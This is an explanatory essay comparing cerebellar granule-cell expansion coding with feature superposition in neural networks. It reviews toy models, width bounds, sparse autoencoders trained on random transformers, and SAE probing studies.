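DPAG (2026), the Oxford department whose researchers did the study's computational modelling, presents the findings as a challenge to the idea that granule cells mainly separate information by making it more complex and high-dimensional. The findings are still consistent with the other half of Marr and Albus's proposal, since the granule cells did separate situations that produced similar activity in the cortex. The mistake was probably to assume that every pair of inputs needs separating. Two positions of the same arm a few milliseconds apart usually need nearly the same response, and if the code separates them, the Purkinje cell has to learn that response twice.

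Two thirds of the granule cells in an eyeblink experiment acquired a new response over several days, so the classic assumption of a fixed granule-cell code is also hard to maintain. Some of the change could come from the mossy fibres, whose signals also change as the animal learns, so the result doesn't prove that the input synapses change. In either case, the Purkinje cell has to learn from a changing code.

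The anatomical predictions have held up better than those about activity. Low fan-in suits both smooth functions and random categories. Xie and colleagues found that a large expansion still helped when the inputs varied in only three ways, if there were enough examples to learn from.

The same was true of the synapses between granule cells and Purkinje cells, many of which are silent, meaning they transmit nothing measurable. Brunel and colleagues showed in 2004 that a Purkinje cell that stores as many random associations as possible, using only excitatory synapses, should have many silent synapses. Xie and colleagues found that the fraction of silent synapses remains high for smooth functions, although lower than for random categories.

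The same anatomical design could therefore serve very different tasks by varying the coding level. Changes in Golgi inhibition or mossy fibre activity can alter this level quickly, so a single region might even use a sparser code at one moment than at another. Experiments have found that granule cells fire at different rates in different parts of the cerebellum. The theory predicts denser activity in regions that control smooth movements and sparser activity in regions that discriminate between complex stimuli, but Xie and colleagues leave testing this prediction to future work.

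## How does superposition differ from expansion?

Expansion gives a layer more units than inputs, while superposition represents more features in a layer than the layer has dimensions. Both depend on sparse activity and thresholds, though they look like opposites. Transformers seem to use both.

### The toy model

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, trained small networks on artificial data with known features. Each input is a list f of m feature values. A value is zero with probability S, the sparsity, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list into d numbers, with d smaller than m:

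h = Wf

Each column wᵢ of W is the direction that represents feature i, so h is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by its feature's value. A decoder then tries to rebuild the list:

f̂ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Training adjusts W and the biases b to lower the squared error, with some features counting for more than others. (Papers on superposition use these letters in conflicting ways. Below, m is always the number of features, d the number of dimensions, and k the number of features active at once.)

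With five features and two dimensions, the number of features the network represented depended on their sparsity. When all features were always active, the network represented the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the other three. At 80% sparsity, it represented four features in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged in a pentagon. A network without the ReLU represented only as many features as it had dimensions, however sparse they were.

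The training loss explains the difference. For a linear network, it is roughly

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − |wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ (wᵢ·wⱼ)²

where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i. Representing a feature reduces the first sum, but if its direction overlaps with others, the second sum grows. This second cost is interference. In a linear network, it always cancels the benefit of squeezing in an extra feature.

The decoder's ReLU turns negative readings into zero, so an active feature can't cause errors through negative overlaps. A negative bias also removes small positive readings, though it weakens the true signals too. The ReLU and bias prevent these errors fully only when one feature is active at a time. As sparsity approaches 100%, nearly all non-empty inputs have only one active feature, so representing more features becomes worthwhile.

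### Two features in one dimension

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case of superposition. Two independent features are each 1 with probability p and otherwise 0. A one-dimensional layer stores their difference, h = f₁ − f₂.

| f₁ | f₂ | h | ReLU(h), the estimate of f₁ | ReLU(−h), the estimate of f₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
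| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A linear decoder can only multiply h by a number and add a constant. Let v = p(1 − p) be the variance of each feature. Then h has variance 2v, and its covariance with f₁ is v, so the best linear decoder explains this share of the variance of f₁:

v² / (v × 2v) = 1/2

The result is the same for f₂ and doesn't depend on p, so sparser features do not help.

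The ReLU decoder makes mistakes only when both features are active, which happens with probability p². It therefore explains

1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p/(1 − p)

of each feature's variance. This is 89% if each feature is active 10% of the time and 99% if each is active 1% of the time. Above one third, the linear decoder does better. A researcher who tested this layer with a linear probe could easily underestimate how well it represents the two features.

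The compression loses information, since h is zero both when neither feature is active and when both are. Whether this matters depends on the task. The sum ReLU(h) + ReLU(−h) is 1 when exactly one feature is active and 0 otherwise, which is the exclusive-or function from the wrist example, so a layer of two threshold units can solve that task from a single compressed number. But no decoder could determine from h whether both features are active.

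Three features fit into a plane if their directions are 120 degrees apart. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with red, green and blue. A dark red made of one third red has the same position in the plane as a salmon made of full red, two thirds green and two thirds blue. If no colour may contain more than two of the three components, each position corresponds to only one colour. Even then, the simple ReLU decoder is inaccurate when two components are active. For full red plus full green, it gives one half for each and zero for blue, so it identifies the active features but understates their strength.

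### Interference between many features

With more features, a linear reading along a direction vᵢ gives

vᵢ·h = (vᵢ·wᵢ) fᵢ + Σⱼ≠ᵢ (vᵢ·wⱼ) fⱼ

where the last sum is the interference. The reading direction vᵢ need not equal wᵢ. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, show that what matters is whether a feature's reading direction is nearly perpendicular to the other features' writing directions. The writing directions themselves can even be strongly correlated with one another.

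Suppose that the residual stream of Qwen3.5-27B, the model compared with the brain circuits earlier, held 82,000 features, as many as its SAE has latents. Suppose also that the features' directions were random and that 50 features were active at a time, each with a value of 1. Nobody has shown that the real model is like this. Two random directions in 5,120 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/√5,120, or 0.014. The overlaps of 50 active features partly cancel, so the typical interference is √(50/5,120), or about 0.1.

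Among 82,000 readings, the largest errors would be about 0.47, nearly five times the typical error. A threshold halfway between 0 and 1 would just about separate the active features from the rest. But if the 50 active features were the ones that overlap most strongly with one inactive feature, their overlaps would add up instead of cancelling, and the reading for that feature would be nearly 2.5 although its true value was zero.

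### How wide the layer must be

The width needed depends on whether the decoder must handle such unlucky combinations. Garg and colleagues require a single linear map that reads every feature to within ε, whichever k features are active. They use random directions, whose overlaps all stay below ε/k if the width is of the order k² log m / ε². Even k overlaps with the same sign then add up to less than ε.

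There is also a proof that no linear map can do much better. At a fixed ε, the width d must be at least of the order (k²/log k) × log(m/k). The matrix of all products vᵢ·wⱼ has rank at most d, and a low-rank matrix can't have ones on its diagonal and tiny values everywhere else. So if the layer is too narrow, any large group of features contains a pair that interferes. Counting these pairs shows that some feature has at least 2k strong interferers, and the interference from at least k of them has the same sign. Activating those k features together produces an error larger than ε.

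Garg and colleagues also show that adding a bias and a ReLU to each reading doesn't significantly change this result. The two-feature example is consistent with their theorem because its ReLU decoder fails when both features are active, and the theorem applies only to decoders that never fail.

The required width need not grow quadratically if rare failures are acceptable. Vompa (2026), in *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition*, shows that when the directions are random and the active features are chosen independently of them, a width of the order k log m / ε² is enough for all the readings to be accurate with high probability. Ivanitskiy and colleagues reach a similar conclusion for a ReLU decoder that only has to identify which features are active. For suitable directions, it can handle about d/log m randomly chosen active features, but only about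 √d if it has to succeed for every combination.

The other way is to use a more powerful decoder. Basis pursuit finds the list of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values among all those that could have produced h. Classical results in compressed sensing, the study of how to recover sparse signals from few measurements, show that this recovers every list with up to k active features exactly. The width only needs to be on the order of k log(m/k) if the feature directions are suitable, and random directions usually are.

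The table lists the widths that these results guarantee are enough for 50 active features out of 82,000, with ε = 0.5 and, where chance is involved, a 1% probability of failure. Smaller widths may also work.

| Decoder | Combinations it must handle | Order of the width | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| One linear map | all | k² log m / ε² | about 545,000 |
| One linear map | nearly all | k log m / ε² | about 6,600 |
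| Sparse optimisation | all | k log(m/k) | about 370, times a constant |

In every row, the number of features appears only inside a logarithm, so a layer can hold a very large number of features as long as few are active at once.

An MLP unit cannot run basis pursuit because it computes only one or two weighted sums before its nonlinearity. Vompa points to evidence that a whole transformer could carry out similar decoding over several steps. If so, a language model might use features packed too densely for a probe or a standard SAE to read.

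### Storing features and computing with them

A network also has to compute new features from old ones. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) defines a layer as computing in superposition if it computes more features than it has neurons. Much of the theory uses the AND of two features, which is 1 only if both are active.

*Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) describes an MLP layer that computes the ANDs of all pairs of m features. Each neuron receives a random subset of the features and has a bias of −1, so it becomes active only if at least two of its inputs are. Averaging the neurons connected to both features in a pair estimates their AND. Other active features sometimes switch on these neurons too, but the average is still accurate if few features are active.

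When each feature has its own input line, the number of neurons needed grows only as (log m)⁸, where m is the number of features. For a million features, (log₂ m)⁸ is already about 25 billion, so this result is about growth and has little bearing on layers of realistic size. If the inputs are themselves in superposition, the number of neurons grows roughly as √m, according to Shi and colleagues. The original abstract gives a higher rate, m^(2/3).

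These neurons look much like Marr's granule cells, with random inputs and a threshold that detects coincidences. But four inputs per cell are too few for this scheme. In the rat, connecting 209,000 granule cells at random to 7,000 fibres would give an average of 0.05 cells that receive both fibres in any given pair, so most pairs would have no cells to average over. Having 100 cells for each pair would take about 150 inputs per cell. The locust's Kenyon cells fit the scheme better because each receives half of the available inputs, so about a quarter of the cells receive both members of any pair.

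Adler and Shavit (2024) show in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that computing features takes far more neurons than storing them. They consider a network design whose weights can be set to compute any chosen list of m′ ANDs in any order. There are m′! possible orders, so the weights must contain about log(m′!) bits, or roughly m′ log m′. A network with a few layers of n neurons has on the order of n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, n must be at least on the order of √(m′ log m′), while storing the same m′ features can take as few as log m′ neurons.

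This limits the network to about n²/log n computed features. But the limit applies to a design that must be able to produce every list, and a single fixed task may need fewer neurons. The construction by Hänni and colleagues doesn't contradict the limit because it has one fixed list, which contains all the pairs.

Errors can also build up from one layer to the next. Hänni and colleagues add layers that clean up the signals, which lets a network of width d imitate a sparse logic circuit up to about d^1.5 wide for nearly all inputs. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) points out that Adler and Shavit come close to d² by applying thresholds after each stage. Their construction restores exact zeros and ones, so errors do not accumulate.

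*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates the width needed to read all the ANDs from a stored vector when each AND has its own threshold unit. For a pair of features, the unit adds the two readings, giving a sum of about 0, 1 or 2, depending on how many of the two are active. With 50 of 82,000 features active, about 4.1 million pairs have one active member, but only 1,225 have two. False alarms are therefore a greater danger than misses, and raising the threshold above 1.5, the midpoint between 1 and 2, helps.

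When k is small enough compared with m, a width of 2k log m is sufficient for all the outputs to be correct with high probability if the threshold is optimal, or 8k log m if it is at the midpoint. Making the *expected* number of errors vanish requires twice either width, because one unusually bad reading of a feature affects every pair that contains it, so rare failures produce many errors at once. For 50 features out of 82,000, the more general formulas give widths between about 8,600 and 12,200, more than the 5,120 dimensions of Qwen's residual stream.

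### Do trained networks compute in superposition?

These constructions show that suitable weights exist, but training might not find them. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to output the absolute values of more features than it had neurons, and it learned to share neurons between features. Shi and colleagues recount a later dispute over a similar task.

In 2025 Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 ReLU neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse features. It did better than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest, which seemed to show that it computed more functions than it had neurons. In 2026 Bhagat and colleagues found that the advantage came from a linear mixture of the features in the target, since it disappeared when they removed the mixture. The mixture came from overlaps between the fixed random directions through which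 the original network read its inputs. Their evidence comes from single training runs, and they did not fully explain how the original network worked.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, also in 2026, trained a network on the task without the mixture. With the usual squared error, the network handled half the features and dropped the others. When they raised the errors to the fourth power instead, the network spread the error evenly and used a shared code, in which five to seven neurons coded each feature and each neuron helped code 10 to 12 features. Moving one feature's pattern of activity to another feature's neurons made the network output the other feature in every pair they tested.

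A calculation shows why the exponent could matter. A network might either drop 50 of 100 features, with an error of 1 on each, or spread the error over all 100, with an error of e on each. Under squared error, spreading is better only if e is below 0.71. Under the fourth power, which gives large errors more weight, the threshold is 0.84. So small networks can learn to compute in superposition, but whether they do depends on the training objective. The experiments do not settle what language models do.

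A polysemantic neuron in a language model doesn't prove superposition, because the features may be at right angles to each other but not aligned with individual neurons. A probe that finds the AND of two features also doesn't prove that the model computed it for a purpose. According to Shi and colleagues, Hänni and colleagues showed that suitable random layers already make all pairwise ANDs readable. The granule layer is useful to a Purkinje cell for much the same reason, since it provides many combinations from which learning can select the ones that matter.

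### Spending cells and saving dimensions

Expansion uses many cells so that a simple readout can learn, while superposition represents more features than it has dimensions, which causes some interference. The added cells in an expansion layer are nonlinear, so the readout can be linear, whereas the toy model of superposition compresses features linearly and needs a nonlinear decoder.

The mathematics of interference is nevertheless similar. A Hebbian Purkinje cell stores associations by summing patterns of granule-cell activity in its weights, w = Σ y^μ h^μ, while the toy model sums feature directions in its activity, h = Σ fᵢwᵢ. Ignoring input noise, the signal-to-noise ratio is dim/P for the Purkinje cell, where P is the number of stored patterns, and about d/k for a feature. One could therefore say that a Purkinje cell holds its memories in superposition, and that the granule layer supplies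 the dimensions that reduce interference between them.

But P is the total number of associations the Purkinje cell has learned, whereas k is only the number of features active at one time. This is why a layer can represent far more features than it has dimensions, while the number of associations a readout can learn grows only in proportion to the number of dimensions.

The two theories also involve very different degrees of sparsity. In the cerebellar models, a coding level of 1 to 10% worked best for learning random categories, and even denser codes worked better for smooth tasks. In superposition, the fraction of features active at once must be much lower. In the example of Qwen's residual stream, 50 active features out of 82,000 (0.06%) was already close to the limit for a midpoint threshold. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained SAEs with one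 million to 34 million latents on the language model Claude 3 Sonnet, and on average fewer than 300 latents were active for each token. However, the SAEs' training penalised activity, so this doesn't measure how many features the model itself uses.

In every transformer block, the MLP layer expands the residual stream into a wider hidden layer and then compresses it again. If the stream holds features in superposition, the hidden units can filter out some of the interference and compute new features before the compression. The hidden layer can also hold features in superposition, since a language model might need far more features than even the 17,408 hidden units of Qwen3.5-27B.

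### The bottleneck before the granule layer

The brain also compresses signals before expanding them. Signals from across the cerebral cortex converge on the pontine nuclei, a relay in the brainstem that supplies about half of the mossy-fibre input to the granule cells. In insects, the glomeruli are a similar bottleneck before the Kenyon cells. This compression is puzzling if the circuit's purpose is to raise the signals' dimension, because a narrow stage can only limit it.

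*Optimal information routing to cerebellum-like structures* (Muscinelli, 2022) presents a theory of these bottlenecks, and Muscinelli, Wagner and Litwin-Kumar published the full version in 2023. In this theory, the bottleneck reshapes the signals so that the later expansion works as well as possible. Applied to smell, the theory explains why receptor signals are grouped into glomeruli and how the glomeruli interact. For movement, it implies that the pontine nuclei select the task-relevant part of cortical activity.

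The granule cells would then expand only the dimensions that matter for the task. This could explain why granule cells are strongly correlated in recordings even though, according to the theory, they expand their input. It would also fit the low-dimensional activity that Garcia-Garcia and colleagues recorded within each of their two tasks.

Like the cerebellar pathway, a transformer has a narrow stage followed by a wide one, but the two narrow stages seem to serve different purposes. The pontine nuclei select the relevant part of the signal, much as the toy model keeps the most important features and drops the others when features are dense. Superposition keeps features that would otherwise be dropped. The pontine nuclei can discard information because the cortex still has it, whereas the residual stream has no other copy within the block and must carry whatever later layers will need. This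 comparison is an inference from the two theories and does not rule out that pontine neurons also hold some features in superposition.

### Does a dense layer imitate a larger sparse one?

Elhage and colleagues suggest that a trained network may be "noisily simulating" a larger, sparser one that has a separate neuron for every feature and no interference. They use this idea to define a feature as a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026) write in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability* that the superposition hypothesis led researchers to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They also caution that the assumption behind both, that features are directions, is at best a useful approximation.

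The hypothesis is hard to test in real models because their true features are unknown. One approach is to distil a known sparse MLP into a dense one. Another would be to calculate the imagined network's connections from the real network's weights, but overlapping directions create spurious connections between features. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025) describes these as a central obstacle to explaining a whole model, rather than its behaviour on one example.

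The granule layer is like the imagined network in being huge, sparsely connected and, in the classic theory, sparsely active. But granule cells respond to mixtures of features, which is the main reason the granule layer isn't a biological version of that network and a dense MLP layer isn't a compressed granule layer. A cell with four inputs from fibres that each carry several variables doesn't stand for one nameable feature. Elhage and colleagues treat "cat" and "car" as features but "cat plus car" as a mixture, and a randomly connected granule cell is more likely to respond to something like the mixture.

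If the wiring is mostly random, a combination, such as a particular command while the arm is in a particular position, doesn't meet the definition of a feature. The definition requires that large networks *reliably* dedicate a neuron to it, and two animals with random wiring will have different sets of combinations. The Purkinje cell can work with either set because it adds up many cells. Losing one of those cells would hardly matter, whereas losing a neuron in the imagined network would remove a whole feature.

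Granule layers are also too active for a hidden layer to represent in superposition. With random directions and a midpoint threshold, the earlier interference estimate gives a minimum width of about 8k ln m for k active features out of m. A hidden layer of 17,408 units could then represent the 209,000 imagined granule cells only if no more than about 180 were active at once, a coding level below 0.1%. Even at a coding level of 10%, about 20,900 granule cells would be active, which is more than the number of units in the MLP layer. The estimate assumes that the cells are active independently. A dense layer might do better by using the cells' shared dependence on the same 7,000 fibres, but it would then be recomputing their responses from those inputs instead of storing each cell as a feature.

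## Is a sparse autoencoder an artificial granule layer?

If a dense layer of a language model simulates a larger, sparser network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to recover that network's units. The SAE's very wide, sparsely active layer looks more like a granule layer than anything inside the language model does. But an SAE learns its input weights, and its wide layer serves a different purpose.

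### How an SAE learns

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on the residual stream after layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight language model. The training data covered 500 million tokens (words or pieces of words), each represented by 2,304 numbers. Each SAE had 73,728 latents, an expansion ratio of 32.

The encoder gives each latent a weighted sum of all 2,304 numbers, plus a bias. This corresponds to the step from mossy fibres to granule cells, but a granule cell sums about four inputs through mostly unstructured wiring, while gradient descent sets all of a latent's weights. According to cerebellar theory, full fan-in should be the better choice when an error signal trains the weights, as it does here.

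A sparsity rule then silences most latents. TopK resembles inhibition by Golgi cells, and JumpReLU resembles a granule cell's threshold. The penalty on activity in older SAEs has no clear counterpart, except perhaps the energy that neurons use to fire. BatchTopK, a newer rule, keeps the largest values across a batch of tokens, so some tokens can have more active latents than others. Golgi cells can't rank responses to inputs that arrive at different times, although the number of active granule cells can also vary.

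The decoder multiplies each active latent by its direction, a list of 2,304 numbers, and adds the results to rebuild the input. The cerebellar equivalent would be a Purkinje cell that learned to copy a mossy fibre.

For the older kind of SAE, the loss for each token is

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_j|

where x is the recorded vector, x̂ is the decoder's reconstruction, z_j is the activation of latent j, and λ sets the price of activity. Gradient descent uses this loss to adjust the decoder and the encoder together. In the classical cerebellar models, errors change only the synapses onto the Purkinje cells.

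Rebuilding x needs no expansion, because a readout connected directly to the inputs could copy them exactly. The SAE needs a wide layer only because it is allowed just a few latents per token, so its dictionary must contain suitable ones for any input. The granule layer, by contrast, helps a Purkinje cell compute functions that it could not compute from the mossy fibres directly.

The outputs of the two layers are also used differently. A Purkinje cell sums input from an enormous number of granule cells, and its output can be right regardless of what any single granule cell responds to. Researchers examine latents one at a time, usually through the texts that activate them most and a description written by another language model, so they need each latent to mean something on its own.

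### What a layer of random units can do

Dasgupta and Tosh (2020), in *Expressivity of expand-and-sparsify representations*, proved how much a readout can learn from untrained units. Their model of the fly's smell circuit scales every input x to length 1, placing it on a sphere in d dimensions. Each of m units has a random direction as its weights. The k units with the largest weighted sums output 1, and the rest output 0. On a sphere, the largest sums belong to the directions closest to the input, so each unit responds to inputs in a small patch around its direction.

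Suppose a readout has to learn a function g. It can give each unit a weight w_j equal to the average value of g over the unit's patch, and then average the weights of the active units:

ĝ(x) = (1/k) Σ w_j, summed over the active units

Every active unit's patch contains x. If g changes by at most L per unit of distance, each average differs from g(x) by at most L times the width of the patch. Adding units makes the patches smaller. With high probability, the error is at most

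c L (4k/m)^(1/(d−1))

where c depends only on d, provided that k is at least of the order d log m. A large enough random layer therefore makes any continuous function linearly readable, to any accuracy. A Hebbian rule can find the weights, since each one depends only on the values of g while its unit is active.

Halving the bound in this guarantee takes 2^(d−1) times as many units, where d is the number of inputs. That is four times as many for three inputs, but about 560 trillion times as many for the fly's 50 glomeruli. Practical results are much better than the bound implies. On classification tasks with tabular data, Asghari and colleagues found that learning the input weights instead of drawing them at random added a median of 3.4 percentage points of accuracy at an expansion ratio of 1, 1.0 at a ratio of 16, and 0.13 at 256.

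Many random directions can also go unused. If the inputs lie on a circle and k is 1, only about m^(1/(d−1)) units ever become active, because the others are too far from the circle to win. In five dimensions, that is about 10 units out of 10,000. Dasgupta and Tosh show that this problem goes away if each unit has its own threshold, set so that it fires for a fraction k/m of inputs. The required width then depends mainly on the dimension of the surface the inputs lie on.

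The same kind of layer can estimate how common an input is. Sinha and Tosh (2026), in *Optimal rates for density and mode estimation with expand-and-sparsify representations*, give each random unit a weight proportional to the fraction of n sample inputs that activated it. Summing the weights of the active units estimates the probability density at x. The largest error shrinks as

(log n / n)^(β/(2β + d − 1))

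where β measures the smoothness of the density. In general, no estimator can achieve a better rate. It is still slow in high dimensions: with 50 inputs and β = 1, ten times as many samples would reduce the error by only about 4%. But the method needs no labels or error signal, only a count for each unit.

None of these units represents anything in particular, but together they support almost any readout. So a readout of SAE latents that works well is evidence about the dictionary as a whole, not about what each latent means. Random units might even have sensible descriptions, because if a language model places similar texts close together, the texts in one patch will have something in common. This is an inference from the geometry, and two groups have run relevant experiments.

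### SAEs on transformers that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained ordinary SAEs on language models with random weights. They used the Pythia models, which have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and compared each trained model with three random versions:

- one with every weight matrix replaced by noise of the same mean and variance
- one with the same treatment, except that it kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent tokens at the model's input and output
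- the model as it was before training began.

As a control, the trained model received a new random vector each time a token appeared, so no token had a consistent representation. The SAEs were 64 times as wide as the residual stream, with 32 latents active per token.

For each SAE, a large language model described 100 latents from the texts that activated them. It then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were those where the latent was active. The SAEs for the trained and random models scored similarly on this test, and both did much better than the control. Reconstruction measures were broadly similar too.

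The latents themselves were less alike. One latent from a random model responded to the word "tasks". Another responded to "Stark" in Starkville, Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark, although its description was about people or entities with authority. To compare the latents, Heap and colleagues measured how widely each one's activation spread across different tokens. The spread increased with depth in trained models, but in random models it was generally smaller and did not increase, so their latents mostly responded to one or a few tokens.

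The revised version, *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, limits the claim of similarity to "many settings". It also adds SAEs trained on a billion tokens instead of 100 million, repeated runs for the smallest model, and a second method of scoring descriptions. The most informative addition is a plot of each latent's score against its spread over tokens, which shows a difference that the average score had hidden. Latents that responded to many different tokens tended to have poor descriptions in random models, but some of those in the trained model had good ones.

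The SAEs on random models found real structure, but it came from the text. Heap and colleagues offer two possible explanations. Language may already consist of sparse features, which random weights preserve. If x = Dz plus noise, with z sparse, then multiplying by a random matrix W gives WDz plus noise, which has the same form. Random layers may also make the structure sparser. In a small test, word vectors became easier to rebuild from sparse latents after passing through a random MLP whose hidden layer was four times as wide as its input. That MLP is a small random expansion layer, so this result fits the cerebellar theory well. The experiments don't show which explanation matters more.

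### SAEs that stay near their random start

Korznikov and colleagues kept the trained language model and randomized parts of the SAE instead. They first used artificial data, for which they knew the true features. Each input was a sum of about 20 features drawn from 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions. The SAEs also had 3,200 latents, with 20 active on average.

When all features were equally common, three of the four types of SAE explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. One of these, BatchTopK, found 3 of the 3,200, counting a cosine above 0.8 as a match. The fourth type, TopK, found 99.9%. When some features were much more common than others, as in real text, TopK found 43% and the other three found 7 to 9%, nearly all of them common features.

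This test is harsh because a single encoding step can't reliably tell active features from inactive ones. By the interference estimate used for superposition, the typical error in reading one feature is √(20/100), or about 0.45. About 400 inactive features would therefore have readings above 0.5, while only 20 features are active. Still, TopK's success in the simpler case shows that the directions were learnable and that an SAE can explain most of the variance without learning them.

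For the real language model, the researchers compared fully trained SAEs with three restricted kinds. The first froze its decoder directions at their random starting values. The second could change each decoder direction, but had to keep its cosine similarity with the starting direction at 0.8 or more. The third froze its random encoder weights and learned only its thresholds and decoder. This random-encoder SAE is the most like a granule layer, except that each of its units receives every input.

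The table gives averages over three runs for BatchTopK SAEs with 160 active latents per token. Probing accuracy measures how well the single best latent identifies a property such as the language of a text, where guessing would score 0.5. The editing test replaces some of the latents for "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". The model should then place Paris in Japan but still give French as the city's language. The editing score averages success at changing the chosen fact and at preserving the others.

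| SAE | Variance explained | Probing accuracy, one latent | Editing score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Random decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Random encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Korznikov and colleagues somewhat overstate their result when they conclude that their baselines match fully trained SAEs on the usual tests. Their main comparison uses the best baseline for each test, and no single baseline does well on all of them. Across 30 comparisons on three layers of two models, the fully trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction in all 30, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20.

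The editing test is also of little use outside this layer. In a later layer of Gemma and in a layer of Llama-3-8B, every kind of SAE scored between 0.48 and 0.54. An edit that had no effect would score about 0.5, because it would preserve every fact and change none. One restricted SAE on Llama explained none of the variance and still scored 0.485, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained one.

A latent that must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its starting direction can still learn a good deal about a feature, though the researchers are right that it will practically never match an arbitrary one exactly. It can turn by up to 37 degrees, enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a feature that was perpendicular to the start, while two random directions in 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of 0.02. Their stricter version, with a minimum cosine of 0.95, limits that cosine to about 0.31.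 It scored 0.64 on probing and 0.68 on editing, which is stronger evidence that these tests don't require well-learned directions.

A latent's description depends on the encoder, because the encoder determines which texts activate the latent. The SAE with a restricted decoder had an unrestricted encoder, and its descriptions predicted activation with 0.88 accuracy, compared with 0.90 for the fully trained SAE. With a random encoder, only about 30% of latents scored above 0.7. So some random units look meaningful, as the geometry suggested, but many more units do when the encoder is trained.

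Korznikov and colleagues present their work as a criticism of the usual tests, not a verdict against SAEs. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any newly proposed SAE.

### Latents against ordinary probes

If latents match the concepts a language model uses, they should help a classifier recognise those concepts, especially when data is scarce. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a headline appeared on the front page. It used activations from Gemma-2-9B and repeated the main tests on Llama-3.1-8B. For each task, it trained a logistic regression on the 16 or 128 latents whose average activation differed most between the two classes. The competing probes used the model's activations directly and included logistic regression, nearest neighbours, decision trees and small neural networks.

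The researchers tested whether adding SAE probes to a set of other methods improved results on new data. For each task, they selected the method that did best on validation data, which avoided picking winners after the fact. With plenty of balanced data, this rule selected an SAE probe for 14 of the 113 tasks, and the average result was slightly worse than without SAE probes. Adding SAE probes also gave no meaningful improvement with as few as two training examples or when one class made up only 5% of the data.

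For two other conditions, the validation data would have been misleading, so the study compared one SAE probe directly with logistic regression. The SAE probe was no better when some training labels were wrong, and it often did worse when the test texts differed from the training texts. One latent detected the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English but was inactive on its French translation. A latent can therefore have a clear meaning that is narrower than the concept a researcher wants.

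Much of the SAE probes' apparent improvement came from an unequal comparison. When these probes could use a latent's highest activation anywhere in the text, they won on 19.6% of the datasets tested, up from 2.2%, but the competing probes still used only the last token. Once the competing probes could also use the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%.

### Was there anything for expansion to add?

We can infer a possible explanation for these results from the cerebellar theory of expansion coding, though Kantamneni and colleagues did not test it. A wide layer helps a readout when the target is not already linearly readable, as in the exclusive-or task. A language model's residual stream has already passed through many expansion layers, and later layers start by taking weighted sums of it, so training should favor keeping useful concepts linearly readable. If a linear probe can already find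 a concept directly, another wide layer would add little.

Their results fit it only loosely. SAE width made little difference to probing, whereas width should matter if the targets needed expansion. But each probe used at most 128 latents regardless of the SAE's width, so it could not benefit from a wider layer in the way a Purkinje cell does. The competing methods also included nonlinear probes, which could have handled any target that was not linearly readable. The direct comparisons with logistic regression are more informative, though the comparison with changed texts covers only eight datasets.

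Linear readability also can't explain why SAE probes sometimes did worse. One cause is that an SAE discards part of the activation, and a probe that uses only a few latents discards more. Another is that a latent can be a poor match for its concept, as the "living room" latent was once the language changed.

A direct test would need targets that a linear probe cannot decode, such as whether a text is in French or about sport, but not both. The experimenter would first have to check that a linear probe fails, because the language model may already have made such combinations linearly decodable, as random layers can. The experimenter would then train one linear readout on all the units of an SAE and another on all the units of a random layer with the same width and coding level. If the explanation is right, the readout from the random layer should be more accurate than the direct probe on these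 targets, but not on linearly decodable ones.

The SAE might not help even then. If it has one latent for French and one for sport, their weighted sum still can't compute exclusive-or. It would need latents with mixed selectivity, which is the opposite of what most SAE researchers want.

### The best case for SAEs

The strongest evidence that latents are meaningful comes from intervening on them. Shi and colleagues point out that a network may not use a feature even if people can describe it well. To show that the network uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and measure the effect on behaviour, as the Qwen team did with the latent for Chinese.

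Kantamneni and colleagues list three other cases. Marks and colleagues used latents to find and remove bias in a classifier, and Smith and Brinkmann used them to identify undesirable features in a model of human preferences. Karvonen and colleagues switched off latents to stop a language model from writing regular expressions. Switching off latents worked better than the alternatives when labelled examples were scarce. Each is a detailed study of a single example, and the comparisons vary in rigour. Other researchers found latents less effective than simpler methods at removing knowledge about bioweapons, and worse than single neurons at separating geographic facts.

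The editing scores from Gemma's layer 12 also give SAEs some support. Fully trained decoder directions scored 0.72, while random ones scored 0.55, barely above an edit with no effect. The directions therefore matter for changing the model's behaviour, though they don't have to be exactly right.

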